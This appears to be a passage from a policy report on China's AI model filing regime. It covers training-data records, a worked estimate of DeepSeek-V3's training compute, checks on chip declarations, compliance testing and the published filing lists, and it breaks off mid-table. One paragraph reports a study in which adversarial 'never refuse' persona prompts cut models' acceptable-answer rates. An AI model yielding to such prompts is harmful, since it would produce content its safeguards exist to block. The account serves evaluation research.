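Suppose a developer pre-trains a chatbot model on text from three sources. It downloads 900 billion tokens from Common Crawl, of which 700 billion are English and 200 billion Chinese. It licenses 8 billion tokens of Chinese news from a mainland publisher, and takes 1 billion tokens of Chinese conversations from users of its existing app.

Common Crawl is an open-source data set, so the developer can check it as a single source. If 3% of the sample is bad, the whole crawl passes. If the developer had collected the same pages itself, each domain would have been a separate source, and the worst domains would have had to be left out. Instead, their pages stay in until the filter removes them.

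The mix of sources causes more trouble. All the English text comes from one source, but the standard requires several for each language. Common Crawl is also foreign, and the two mainland sources together provide about 1% of the tokens, which an assessor may not consider reasonable. If the developer counts in tokens (the standard doesn't specify a unit), the users' conversations make up about 0.5% of the Chinese text, which is too small for a source under the companion's rule. The developer would need a second source of English text and probably more mainland data. It would also have to either increase the conversations from 1 billion tokens to about 2.1 billion or leave them out.

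After the developer fixes these problems, its records for the three original sources would look roughly like this. The middle column is inferred from the 2024 report rules and the Guangzhou list.

| Source | What probably reaches the regulator | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | The name of the data set, its licence and the results of the source checks | The text itself and the log of page addresses |
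| Licensed news | The publisher's name and the result of the contract review, perhaps with the contract as evidence | The articles, the publisher's proof and the other transaction records |
| Users' conversations | The terms under which users agree, and a statement that the developer has their authorisation | The conversations, the individual authorisations and, under the companion standard, an identifier for each user |

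The regulator would also see the results of the final test. It might read that 97.2% of 4,000 texts passed the human check, meaning reviewers found 112 bad ones. Neither version of the standard requires the developer to send those texts or the rest of the training data.

An assessor could see much more than the regulator does. The appendix describes an assessor who opens logs, samples the data and interviews the person responsible for intellectual property. But the assessor may well work for the developer or for a firm that the developer pays. Officials who want to see more can question the developer under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, and a developer that follows the companion standard would have the records to answer in detail.

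### What the rules leave unasked

The list of sources probably helps officials tell which companies pre-train their own models, something the filing numbers don't show. A company that reports an enormous web crawl and a large news archive has very likely done some pre-training, while one that reports only a few thousand hand-written answers has probably fine-tuned someone else's model. Officials would also learn whether a developer depends on foreign data and where it buys the rest.

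Officials would learn much less about quantities. The basic standard doesn't require developers to report the total amount of data or each source's share. The companion's 1% rule sets a minimum share but doesn't require developers to report the actual one. Even the amounts in storage would be an imperfect guide to the training mix, because developers often train on some sources several times. If the developer in the example went through its news archive five times and Common Crawl once, it would train the model on 40 billion tokens of news instead of 8 billion. If the CAC's form requires token counts, as Peking University's does, officials would at least know the totals.

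The basic standard has no separate category for synthetic data, meaning training data that a model generated. Data that a developer produces itself counts as self-collected, and the developer has to record when and where it originated. A developer could therefore have its own model write 100 billion tokens of mathematics exercises and report them under the same heading as a web crawl.

The companion standard requires more useful records for fine-tuning. A developer that fine-tunes on the output of a generative AI service must record who provides the service, which version it used and when it obtained the data. These records would help an official trace a distilled model to the exact version of the model it learned from.

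But the clause doesn't apply to synthetic data used in pre-training, and because it refers to output from a "service", it may not cover an open model that the developer runs on its own chips. The records also stay with the developer unless someone asks for them, and a developer that copied a competitor's answers in breach of the competitor's terms has an obvious reason not to keep them. Under the same standard, developers are supposed to record and publish the date and content of each round of fine-tuning, but the assessment method only covers whether they recorded this information.

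Neither standard specifically requires developers to disclose reinforcement-learning environments. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The environment consists of the tasks, the software in which the model works and the scoring rules. Developers use this method heavily for models that write software or solve problems in many steps. The basic standard mentions it only as a way to correct safety problems found after release. A developer might have to document the text of the tasks, since the companion standard counts prompts as fine-tuning data, but not the software, the scoring rules or the number of attempts. Two companies could therefore report the same sources even if only one had trained its model on millions of programming tasks.

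## How far a filing reveals training compute

If the CAC's form asks for token counts, an official has one of the two numbers needed to estimate training compute; the other is the model's size. An official could also estimate compute from the chips a developer used, but would need to know more than the number of chips.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

The token estimate is the rule of thumb from the start of the report, 6 × parameters × training tokens. The JAX guide *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* shows where the 6 comes from. To predict the next token, a chip multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. To learn from the error, it then calculates how much each parameter contributed to it. It also calculates how much the inputs to each layer contributed, so that it can correct the earlier layers. Each of these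 calculations takes another two operations per parameter, which makes six operations per parameter for every token.

The token count has to include repeats. *Estimation*, in which the research organisation Epoch AI explains how it fills in its database of AI models, multiplies the size of the data set by the number of times the developer trained on it.

The number of parameters needs more care because many large models are now mixtures of experts. Much of such a model consists of separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The chips do no computation for the experts that a token skips, so the formula should use the *active* parameters, those the model uses for one token.

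The hardware estimate starts from the chips:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations per second a chip could perform if it never had to wait. It depends on the chip model and the number format, because a chip can usually do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Time is the length of the training run. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve, which Epoch AI puts at around 30–50% for large runs. Chips lose the rest mostly while they wait for data from memory or from one another.

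Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because the hardware estimate usually involves guessing utilisation. Its study of what drives the growth of training compute had utilisation estimates for only 22 models.

### Both estimates for DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. It is no longer a recent model, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives nearly all the quantities in both formulas. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The token estimate is therefore:

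6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Someone who used all 671 billion parameters by mistake would get 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high.

For the hardware estimate, the report gives 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and 2.788 million chip-hours. DeepSeek used 2.664 million of those hours for pre-training, 119,000 to teach the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It used the 14.8 trillion tokens in pre-training, so the fair comparison counts only the pre-training hours, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds.

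The report doesn't give the H800's peak speed. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper on the hardware, the H800 resembles Nvidia's H100, but has slower links between chips and is slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which language models don't need. The H100's peak is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 30–50% utilisation, the hardware estimate is:

9.6 billion × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 to 0.5 ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ to 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

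The token estimate falls inside this range and implies a utilisation of about 35%, so DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other. A simpler calculation also supports this. At the report's rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, training on 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on 2,048 chips.

Even an official who knew the chip model, the number of chips and the exact hours could get the training compute wrong by a factor of two or three, because the hardware estimate also depends on the number format. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, for which the H800's peak speed is twice as high as for 16-bit numbers. Using the 8-bit peak with the usual utilisation would give 5.7 × 10²⁴ to 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about two to three times the token estimate.

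### What remains when fields are missing

If DeepSeek had filled in a form like Peking University's instead of publishing a technical report, officials would have learned that it used 2,048 Nvidia chips and 14.8 trillion tokens of training data, and where any outside servers were. They would not have learned the chip model, the length of the run or the number of parameters.

A model trained on that many tokens could plausibly have between 10 billion and 200 billion active parameters. The compute estimate based on tokens therefore ranges from 9 × 10²³ to 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 20. The official could not tell whether the run passed 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in EU law, because that depends on whether the model has more than about 113 billion active parameters.

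The chip count hardly helps in estimating training compute. Epoch AI attributes the growth of training compute mainly to more chips, faster chips and longer runs, and a chip count covers only the first. If the chips could be anything from an H20, a much slower model that Nvidia made for China, to an H800, and the run could have lasted from two weeks to six months, the hardware estimate alone ranges from 1.1 × 10²³ to 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of about 140.

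The table combines the two estimates, starting with the token and chip counts and adding one field at a time. It assumes 16-bit arithmetic and 30–50% utilisation.

| What the official knows | Possible training compute (FLOP) | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 9 × 10²³ to 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
| Tokens, number of chips and maker | 9 × 10²³ to 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 18 |
| The same, plus the chip model (H800) | 9 × 10²³ to 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 18 |
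| The same without the chip model, plus the length of the run (54 days) | 9 × 10²³ to 4.7 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
| The same without either, plus active parameters (37 billion) | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 |

The number of active parameters would narrow the range most. With that field, the official could calculate the compute directly, without the chip count. The form would have to ask for *active* parameters, since a developer asked only for "parameters" could truthfully answer 671 billion.

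The chip model does not narrow the range in this example because the H800 is the fastest chip the official had considered. If the chip had been an H20, the upper limit would have fallen to 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Together, the chip model and the length of the run would narrow the range to 2.8–4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is nearly as informative as the parameter count but requires two fields instead of one.

If the filing had a field for training compute, officials would have to trust each developer's arithmetic, and developers may not all count the same thing. A company that fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 could report only its own fine-tuning or include the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek used to train the base model. Epoch AI includes the base model's compute in a fine-tuned model's total and records the fine-tuning compute separately. If 100 companies that fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 did the same in their filings,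 an official who added up the totals would count DeepSeek's run 100 times.

The token field is similarly ambiguous, because developers enter the amount of data in it and often train on the same data several times. A developer that trained four times on 3.7 trillion tokens could enter 3.7 trillion, and the official's estimate would be a quarter of the true figure.

### Compute outside the final run

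Even a perfect estimate of the final run would leave out much of what a developer does with its chips. DeepSeek says the costs in its report exclude earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* describes some of that work. DeepSeek's engineers tried each new technique on small models, did a little tuning at large scale, and then combined the techniques in one full training run. For example, they tested 8-bit training on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. Neither paper gives the total compute for these experiments.

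Failed runs are also easy to miss. DeepSeek reports that it never had to go back to an earlier version of the model while training V3, but other developers may have to. Suppose a run like V3's had collapsed after 10 trillion tokens and the developer had restarted from scratch. The chips would have processed 24.8 trillion tokens and performed 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but an estimate based on the finished model's training tokens would still be 3.3 × 10²⁴. The developer could report chip-hours for both attempts or only for the successful one.

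Reinforcement learning causes a different problem, because the model generates much of its own training material. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes another six. If a model of V3's size generated 2 trillion tokens and trained on all of them, it would use about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 18% of V3's pre-training compute. None of those tokens would be in the data the developer collected beforehand, so a form about data sets could miss them entirely. This hardly mattered for V3, because all the training that followed pre-training and the extension to longer texts took less than 0.2% of the chip-hours.

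DeepSeek also distilled reasoning ability from its R1 series into V3, but V3's 2.788 million chip-hours don't include the compute used for R1. An official estimating how much compute contributed to V3's abilities would have to add at least some of R1's. Official records that listed only finished models and their final runs would therefore understate how much a laboratory can train. The number of chips the laboratory has and how heavily it uses them over a year would be a better measure.

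### The chip clause in the 2024 standard

For a time, the standard behind the security assessment covered chips. TC260's February 2024 version required developers to assess the supply-chain security of the chips, software, tools and computing power they used to train and run the model, and to focus on whether the supply was continuous and stable. It also recommended chips with secure boot, which checks the software a chip starts with.

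Developers had to give a result and evidence for each provision, so they would have had to write something about their chips. A developer might have explained that it had enough Nvidia chips for two years and was moving to Huawei's. Officials would have learned that the developer depended on foreign hardware, but they might not have learned how many chips it had, and the clause did not require it to say how long it had used them. Officials would have learned even less from the provision on secure boot, because it was a recommendation, and a developer that missed a recommendation could still receive the best overall result.

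The next draft, SAMR's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024), was published that May. It kept both the requirement and the recommendation in the clause but moved the clause from the chapter on safety measures to the one on the model.

The final version from SAMR contains neither. It still requires developers to keep the computers they train on separate from those that serve users, and to audit their code and development software for security problems. An assessor checking this separation may see the training servers, but the method only covers whether the two are separate, and separate virtual networks on shared hardware can be enough.

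The final standard contains no explanation for the clause's removal. The drafters may have decided that chip supply had little to do with the safety of a chatbot's answers. Developers, several large ones of which helped draft the standard, may also not have wanted to describe their chip supply in writing. Local offices that expect the 2024 report format might still ask about supply chains, but the current standard no longer provides a basis for doing so.

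### Whether officials could trust declarations about chips

A developer may have good reasons to be vague about its hardware. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and in October 2023 it extended the restrictions to the H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with an early version of the rules. Chinese filings don't go to American officials, but a developer that listed smuggled H100s in one could lose its supplier if the information leaked, so it would probably prefer to leave them out.

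A developer with smuggled chips could answer Peking University's form truthfully, because "2,048, Nvidia" would be true of both H800s and smuggled H100s. This probably makes the answers more honest, but they are much less useful for estimating compute. If the form asked for the chip model, some developers would have a reason to give a false one. Others might exaggerate their use of Chinese chips if they thought officials would approve.

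The easiest check is to calculate whether the declared figures are consistent. Suppose a developer declared 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, but only 500 H800s for 54 days. The chips would have had to run at 142% of their 16-bit peak, which is impossible, or at 71% of their 8-bit peak, which is far above the usual range. A reviewer would know that at least one of the figures was wrong. But this check only catches careless lies, because a developer that halved both the token count and the length of the run would submit consistent figures.

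To catch a careful lie, a reviewer would need evidence from someone other than the developer. When a developer rents its chips, the best source is the cloud company, whose invoices should show the type and number of chips and the hours rented. Peking University's form asks for the name and location of any outside cloud company, so officials would know whom to ask, though they would have much less power over a company abroad.

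A developer that trains in its own data centre still has to buy electricity. Epoch AI estimates a cluster's peak power by multiplying the chips' power by 1.82 to account for the rest of the servers, and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses. For 2,048 chips at 700 watts each, this gives 2.8 megawatts. If the site drew 10 megawatts throughout the run, the developer either had more chips or was also using the site for something else.

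Chip identifiers could help confirm that the declared chips exist. CSAC's *Technical Specification for Security of Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Chips in Data Centers* (2025), an industry-association standard in force since 28 May 2026, requires every AI chip to have a unique identifier. A tester can confirm the identifier from the manufacturer's documents or read it from the chip with a command. Officials could ask each developer for a list of identifiers and look for chips that two developers both claimed, or compare the list with a manufacturer's sales records.

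But the standard is for chip design and testing, not for filings, and it has no rules on supply chains. Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chip companies helped write it, while Nvidia is not among the drafters. It recommends, but does not require, that chips be able to prove their identity with a digital certificate, which would be much harder to fake than a number on a list. And even if a list of 2,048 chips were genuine, the developer could have left off another 2,048.

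Officials could also try to estimate training compute by testing the model, since the dossier gives them test accounts. Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores for some models whose developers publish very little. It fits curves to models whose scores and training compute are both known, then uses them to estimate the compute behind a new model's scores. The method is rough, and distillation makes it less accurate, because a model trained on a stronger model's outputs can score higher than its own training compute would suggest.

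The speed of the answers is an even poorer guide to the size of the model. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calculates that the same model could produce at most about 67 tokens per second for each user when one kind of network connects the chips, and about 1,200 when a much faster one does. If a developer publishes a model's weights, however, anyone can count the parameters, so officials could check the parameter count, the most useful field missing from the filing, without asking for it.

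Officials would have to decide to make any of these checks. The assessment methods in the 2025 standard do not include counting chips, reading a cloud company's invoices or comparing declared hardware with a data centre's electricity use.

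## How filings are tested and which offices see them

Officials who review a model filing mostly check the developer's documents and the model's answers. The provincial internet office does this first, and the national CAC then repeats it. Under the Guangzhou guide, a developer that fails the provincial review can make the requested changes and resubmit, but one that fails the national review has to start a new filing. Starting again takes much longer, so provincial offices may hold back a doubtful model until they expect it to pass the national review.

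In 2024, some lawyers told Bit Wise that the provincial offices tested models themselves, while others said that these offices only forwarded documents to the national CAC. Going by the Guangzhou guide, the Guangdong office does its own testing, but other provinces may work differently.

Some of the lawyers also said that the CAC had hired outside agencies to run tests, but Bit Wise could not identify them. At least two state institutes have suitable tools. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which helped write the 2025 standard, built a set of safety questions with Fudan University. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used these questions to test 20 models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, has a benchmark of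 400,000 Chinese prompts, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). There is no public evidence that either institute tests models for the CAC.

CAC auditors also visited ByteDance, Alibaba and the start-ups Moonshot and 01.AI and reviewed their training data, according to July 2024 media reports summarised in Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* An auditor on site could see far more than the dossier contains, but it is unclear whether such visits are routine or were limited to well-known developers.

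### What the tests measure

The CAC doesn't publish its test questions or the scores a model needs to pass. The best guide to them is the 2025 national standard, GB/T 45654. Developers follow it in their own assessments, and it is also a reference for regulators and outside evaluators. It lists 31 risks: the 29 that developers must filter out of their training data, plus inaccurate and unhelpful answers. The last two matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical or financial information.

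The standard's appendix describes a keyword list and three banks of questions:

| Tool | Minimum size | What it must cover | Sample in the test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 10,000 keywords, updated weekly | The 17 political and discrimination risks | None | None |
| General test questions | 2,000, updated monthly | All 31 risks | 1,000 for human graders and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers acceptable in each check |
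| Questions the model should refuse | 500, updated monthly | The 17 political and discrimination risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500, updated monthly | China's political system, history, culture and similar subjects, plus gender, age, occupation and health | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 90% mark applies to what the standard calls model-generated content, which is the model's direct output before any other processing. A developer whose model falls short therefore has to improve the model, because a better filter would not change the score. The test account without the added moderation layer presumably lets officials check the direct output.

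The requirement in the last row keeps developers from passing with a model that refuses every question about China. In 2024, most Chinese chatbots rejected sensitive questions, and Baidu's told users to "try a different question". By then, the CAC had limited how many questions a model could decline, according to a Financial Times article quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*.

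On paper, the pass marks are quite lenient. Suppose a developer builds the smallest permitted question banks, and 50 of the 2,000 general questions and 20 of the 500 refusal questions are about separatism. A random test would include about 25 of those general questions and 12 of those refusal questions. A model that got all of them wrong and everything else right would still pass both tests, with about 97.5% on the general test and 96% on the refusal test.

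Officials would be unlikely to approve such a model, and they don't seem to apply the published marks mechanically. One company failed its first round for reasons it did not understand and passed after some guesswork, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Euronews (2024). Some companies may also have to prepare far more questions than the standard requires. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024 that the CAC wanted 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline, as quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*. A later Journal report, relayed by 9to5Mac (2025), puts the number at 2,000, the minimum in the standard. The higher figures came from unnamed people familiar with the matter and may apply only to some companies.

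The score also depends on who grades the answers. Cui and colleagues had three legal experts independently judge the answers to 249 questions. Their agreement was 0.61, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model close to the pass mark could therefore pass with one grader and fail with another.

### Why the review takes months

Fixing a model to pass one test can make it fail another. Suppose a model fails because it refuses only 276 (92%) of the 300 questions it should refuse. The developer fine-tunes it to be more cautious. In the next round it refuses 297 of them, but fails because it also refuses 21 (7%) of the 300 harmless questions. The developer then needs a third round to find a balance. Each round requires new training examples, more fine-tuning, an internal test and a wait for the office. The national review comes after all of this.

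Filing a company's own model reportedly takes two to five months. In February 2026 Beijing officials claimed to have cut the average from four months to two by giving each company one-on-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). It is unclear when officials start counting. If they start at the formal submission, the average leaves out any time spent on guidance beforehand.

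The evidence of a staff shortage is thin, consisting mainly of one lawyer's remark to Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up with filings. This is plausible because the CAC had relaxed its security assessments for data exports that spring, partly for the same reason. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize the filing process for large models" and reduce companies' costs. There seem to be no public figures on how many people review models.

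The offices have since completed filings much faster. The CAC had completed 190 filings by August 2024, a year after the Interim Measures took effect, or about 16 a month. The total rose from 663 at the start of December 2025 to 1,245 at the end of October 2026, or about 53 a month. The pace is uneven, and only 48 services completed a model filing in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The totals don't show whether the offices sped up by hiring people, outsourcing more of the testing or making the tests easier to pass.

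Beijing's office has the largest workload, with about 30% of the country's filed models, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). Its total rose from 163 in mid-November 2025 to 216 at the end of February 2026, or about 15 a month. At that rate, the office has about 30 filings open at a time if each takes two months, or about 60 if each takes four. Even 30 would be a lot of work if officials test each model themselves, perhaps several times.

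The CAC also handles the older algorithm filings. It was approving 250 to 300 generative tools a month in that registry in 2025, according to Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* (2025), but officials don't test those products.

### What officials can learn about capability

A high pass rate means that a model's answers are acceptable, which has little to do with how difficult a task the model can do. The results from Cui and colleagues illustrate this. They put 2,303 questions to 20 models, of which 2,100 came from the CESI and Fudan set and 203 were new questions about China's constitution. Three other AI models judged the answers, after legal experts had corrected some of their earlier verdicts. Some of the scores were:

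| Model | Developer's country | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | United States | 98.3% |
| Qwen3 | China | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | United States | 95.7% |
| Gemma2-27B | United States | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | China | 86.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | United States | 84.2% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is far more capable than Google's Gemma2-27B, but an official who judged capability by these scores would rank Gemma higher. The official would also rank a DeepSeek model with only 7 billion parameters above Gemini. The scores don't separate Chinese models from foreign ones very well either, since 5 of the 11 foreign models met the compliance threshold. The scores come from an academic study, and the CAC's own tests may differ, but the study used questions from a state institute that helped write the standard.

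The result also depends on how adversarial the test prompts are. Cui and colleagues repeated the test on some of the models, this time instructing them to adopt a hostile persona and never refuse. The share of acceptable answers fell from 97.0% to 90.6% for the Chinese models and from 88.6% to 61.4% for the foreign ones. The standard tells developers to monitor for malicious prompts but sets no separate pass mark for them, so two testers could get quite different results from the same model.

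The Standardization Administration of China's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分:评测指标与方法* (2025) is a national standard with metrics for how well a large model understands and generates content. But GB/T 45654 doesn't list it among the documents an assessor has to apply, so a developer can apparently complete a filing without a score from it.

Officials could still use the test accounts to run their own capability benchmarks, though no public report shows that they do. The results would soon be out of date. After an important update, GB/T 45654 requires the developer to reassess the model in-house and keep a record, but it doesn't require another official test, so the version officials tested may be several updates behind the one the public is using.

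### Cyber, biological and autonomy risks

None of the standard's 31 risks is about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, help someone make a biological weapon or act outside its developer's control. The closest are broad categories such as endangering national security, promoting terrorism and endangering someone's health. A developer could put a question about growing a dangerous pathogen under one of these, and some probably do.

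Even then, the tester would learn only whether the model refuses. A model that could give expert help with pathogens and one that could give none both pass if they refuse to answer. The unmoderated account doesn't solve this problem, because fine-tuning builds many refusals into the weights. To find out what the model could do, a tester would have to get around the refusals or use a version without the refusal training, which the Guangzhou list doesn't include.

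The standard's cybersecurity provisions are about protecting the model. Developers have to look for backdoors, audit their code and watch for attacks through user input. The standard no longer includes the advice in TC260's 2024 version to watch for self-replication, malware and biological weapons.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, conclude that China's AI rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, and much less the prevention of catastrophes. They recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks, which they would hardly need to do if the filing already included them. Several Chinese organisations have nevertheless addressed these risks outside the filing system:

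- TC260 and CNCERT, the national cyber emergency centre, updated their AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. It covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but it is not binding.
- CAICT reported in November 2025 on tests of 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen, and rated two as high risk. One concern was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code.
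- DeepSeek has reportedly tested its own models for self-replication and offensive cyber abilities, but it has not published the results.

China has people who can run such tests, but there is no evidence that the results become part of a filing or that CAC reviewers ask for them. The CAC doesn't disclose what it tests, so reviewers may be asking informally. The insiders Bit Wise spoke to in 2024 all expected content to be the main concern.

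### Registration or licensing

Officials' power in the review depends on whether they can stop a launch. In a registration system, officials record what a company tells them, while in a licensing system the company needs their permission to launch. Angela Huyue Zhang saw the Chinese system as closer to registration, while Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, saw it as closer to licensing.

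The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed in 2024 described rounds of fine-tuning that could keep a model offline until officials were satisfied, which mostly supports Sheehan's view of public chatbots. Angela Huyue Zhang's description fits the older algorithm filing much better. It may also have been right about some companies' models, since the lawyers said that procedures differed between companies and could change within three months.

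Later evidence also suggests that filing works like licensing. The Guangzhou guide calls the provincial stage 审批, the usual word for official approval. It gives no deadline for the decision, whereas officials have 30 working days for an algorithm filing. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) uses similar wording. It says that Beijing "recommended" the model behind Mercedes-Benz's in-car assistant, that several national authorities reviewed it, and that the product was "approved for operation".

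The notice describes a national filing for the Mercedes-Benz assistant. The lighter application registration would seem to be enough, since the assistant uses a ByteDance model that already had a filing. Mercedes-Benz may have changed the model, or officials may have been more cautious with a foreign company.

Officials also appear to want a lighter procedure. Beijing coaches applicants, many apps can now use registration, and some officials are reluctant to regulate too much, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025). These changes make approval quicker or exempt some products from the full review, but a company still can't launch its own public model without a filing number, so the model filing still works as a licence in practice.

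### Who holds the information

The dossiers go to the provincial internet offices and the national CAC. The CAC issued the Interim Measures with six other agencies, listed by the Han Kun lawyers 解 and 赵: the National Development and Reform Commission, the ministries of Education, Science and Technology, Industry and Information Technology, and Public Security, and the national broadcasting administration. Joint issuance doesn't show that these six see the filings, and according to Bit Wise, only the CAC enforces the filing requirement. The police would have had a role in the temporary "security assessment 2.0" of summer 2023.

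The best evidence that other agencies take part is the Mercedes-Benz notice, which mentions a review by "multiple national authorities". It names only the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which is the CAC under its party name. The others could be police or industry officials, and they may have seen the whole dossier or only a summary.

Other agencies' research institutes have helped design the tests. The public security ministry's Third Research Institute and the State Information Center were among the organisations that drafted the 2025 standard. Their staff know what a filing should contain, but helping to draft the standard doesn't give them access to any company's answers.

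The CAC has little reason of its own to study computing power, because its expertise is in online content. Sheehan wrote in a Carnegie Endowment (2023) paper that the CAC's leading position in AI governance might weaken as regulation moves beyond online content. The offices that plan data centres, subsidise computing or fund research would have more use for information about training, and they collect some of it themselves.

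In Shanghai, for example, the Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization runs a subsidy programme that offers companies vouchers for renting AI computing power, buying training data and using other companies' models (*上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知*, 2026). Companies can apply for a computing voucher themselves or through their computing supplier, which uses a city platform for allocating computing resources. The commission can therefore learn which companies rent computing power for AI development and probably how much they spend on it.

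Suppose a Shanghai laboratory claims a voucher for 1,000 rented chips and files a chatbot six months later. The commission would have a record of the chips, and the internet office would have the list of training data. An official with both could estimate the training run much better than either office could alone, and could match the records with little more than the company's name. But the vouchers don't cover computing power from an affiliated company, so a large firm that trains in its own group's data centres might not appear in the commission's records.

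No public document shows that the two Shanghai offices compare these records, or that the national CAC routinely passes dossiers to the ministries that plan computing or fund research. Agencies may share them privately, and party leaders could easily order this because the CAC sits directly under them. The industry offices have a much smaller known role in filings. Guangzhou's industry bureau publishes the filing guide for local companies, but the companies submit their dossiers to the provincial internet office.

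## What the published lists show about who builds models

The CAC publishes lists of the models, applications and algorithms that have completed its procedures. The lists name thousands of companies, including many little known abroad, so researchers use them to study who develops AI in China. The lists are much less useful for finding out who trains large models, since each entry is only a line in a table.

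### What an entry contains

The table shows the fields that Trivium China found in the CAC's records of model filings, with the entries for a logistics model from Cainiao, an Alibaba subsidiary.

| Field | Cainiao's entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Cainiao logistics large model |
| Filing company | Cainiao |
| Province | Zhejiang |
| Date | 16 January 2024, going by the filing number |
| Filing number | ZheJiang-CaiNiaoWuLiuDaMoXing-20240116 |

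The filing number combines the province, the model's name in Latin letters and a date, so it repeats most of the entry. For companies owned by the central government, the prefix ZhongYangQiYe ("central enterprise") replaces the province. For example, ZhongYangQiYe-QianRang-202406200001 is the number for an air-travel model from a company under the civil aviation authority.

Entries in the older algorithm registry have numeric codes and a few more fields, such as the type of algorithm, its purpose and the product that uses it. They also show whether a company serves users directly or supplies the technology to other businesses.

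Neither kind of entry has a field for the model's version, number of parameters, base model, training data or chips. The listed province does not reliably show where training took place, because it normally reflects where the company has its offices, and the company may train in a data centre in another province.

The lists are also awkward to use. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) point out in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* that the CAC has no public page for searching them. It releases entries in batches as Word documents, which researchers have to combine themselves. Provincial offices announce their own batches of model filings and registrations between the national notices.

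### How the lists have grown

The CAC's list contained 346 filed services in March 2025 and about 3.6 times as many by the end of October 2026. The table gives the totals since the end of 2025 and the increase from the previous row.

| Date | Filed services | Added | Registered applications | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | | 435 | |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 48 | 481 | 46 |
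| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 72 | 530 | 49 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 120 | 598 | 68 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 124 | 731 | 133 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 133 | 955 | 224 |

The October totals come from the latest notice of the Cyberspace Administration of China, published on 20 November 2026. The earlier totals come from reports on previous notices: Digital Policy Alert for February, Mondaq for April, Sabio for June, and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) for August. Subtracting the January and February additions from the February totals gives the figures for the end of 2025. These are consistent with the headline of China Daily's December 2025 article, *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China*.

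Registrations have grown especially fast since the summer of 2026. According to Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), Beijing announced a batch of 106 in November, more than the whole country had added between January and April. One likely reason is a national campaign, begun in April, against companies that had failed to file or register. The totals reflect how well companies comply as well as how much they build, so some of the new entries may be products that had been on the market for a year or more.

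ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) warns that the totals do not equal the number of models developed in China or the number of companies in the industry. A company can have several filings, a filing can cover a family of models, and hundreds of applications can call the same model.

### Three studies of the lists

Three studies have combined the CAC's lists, but each counted something different.

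| Study | Data up to | What it counted | Total |
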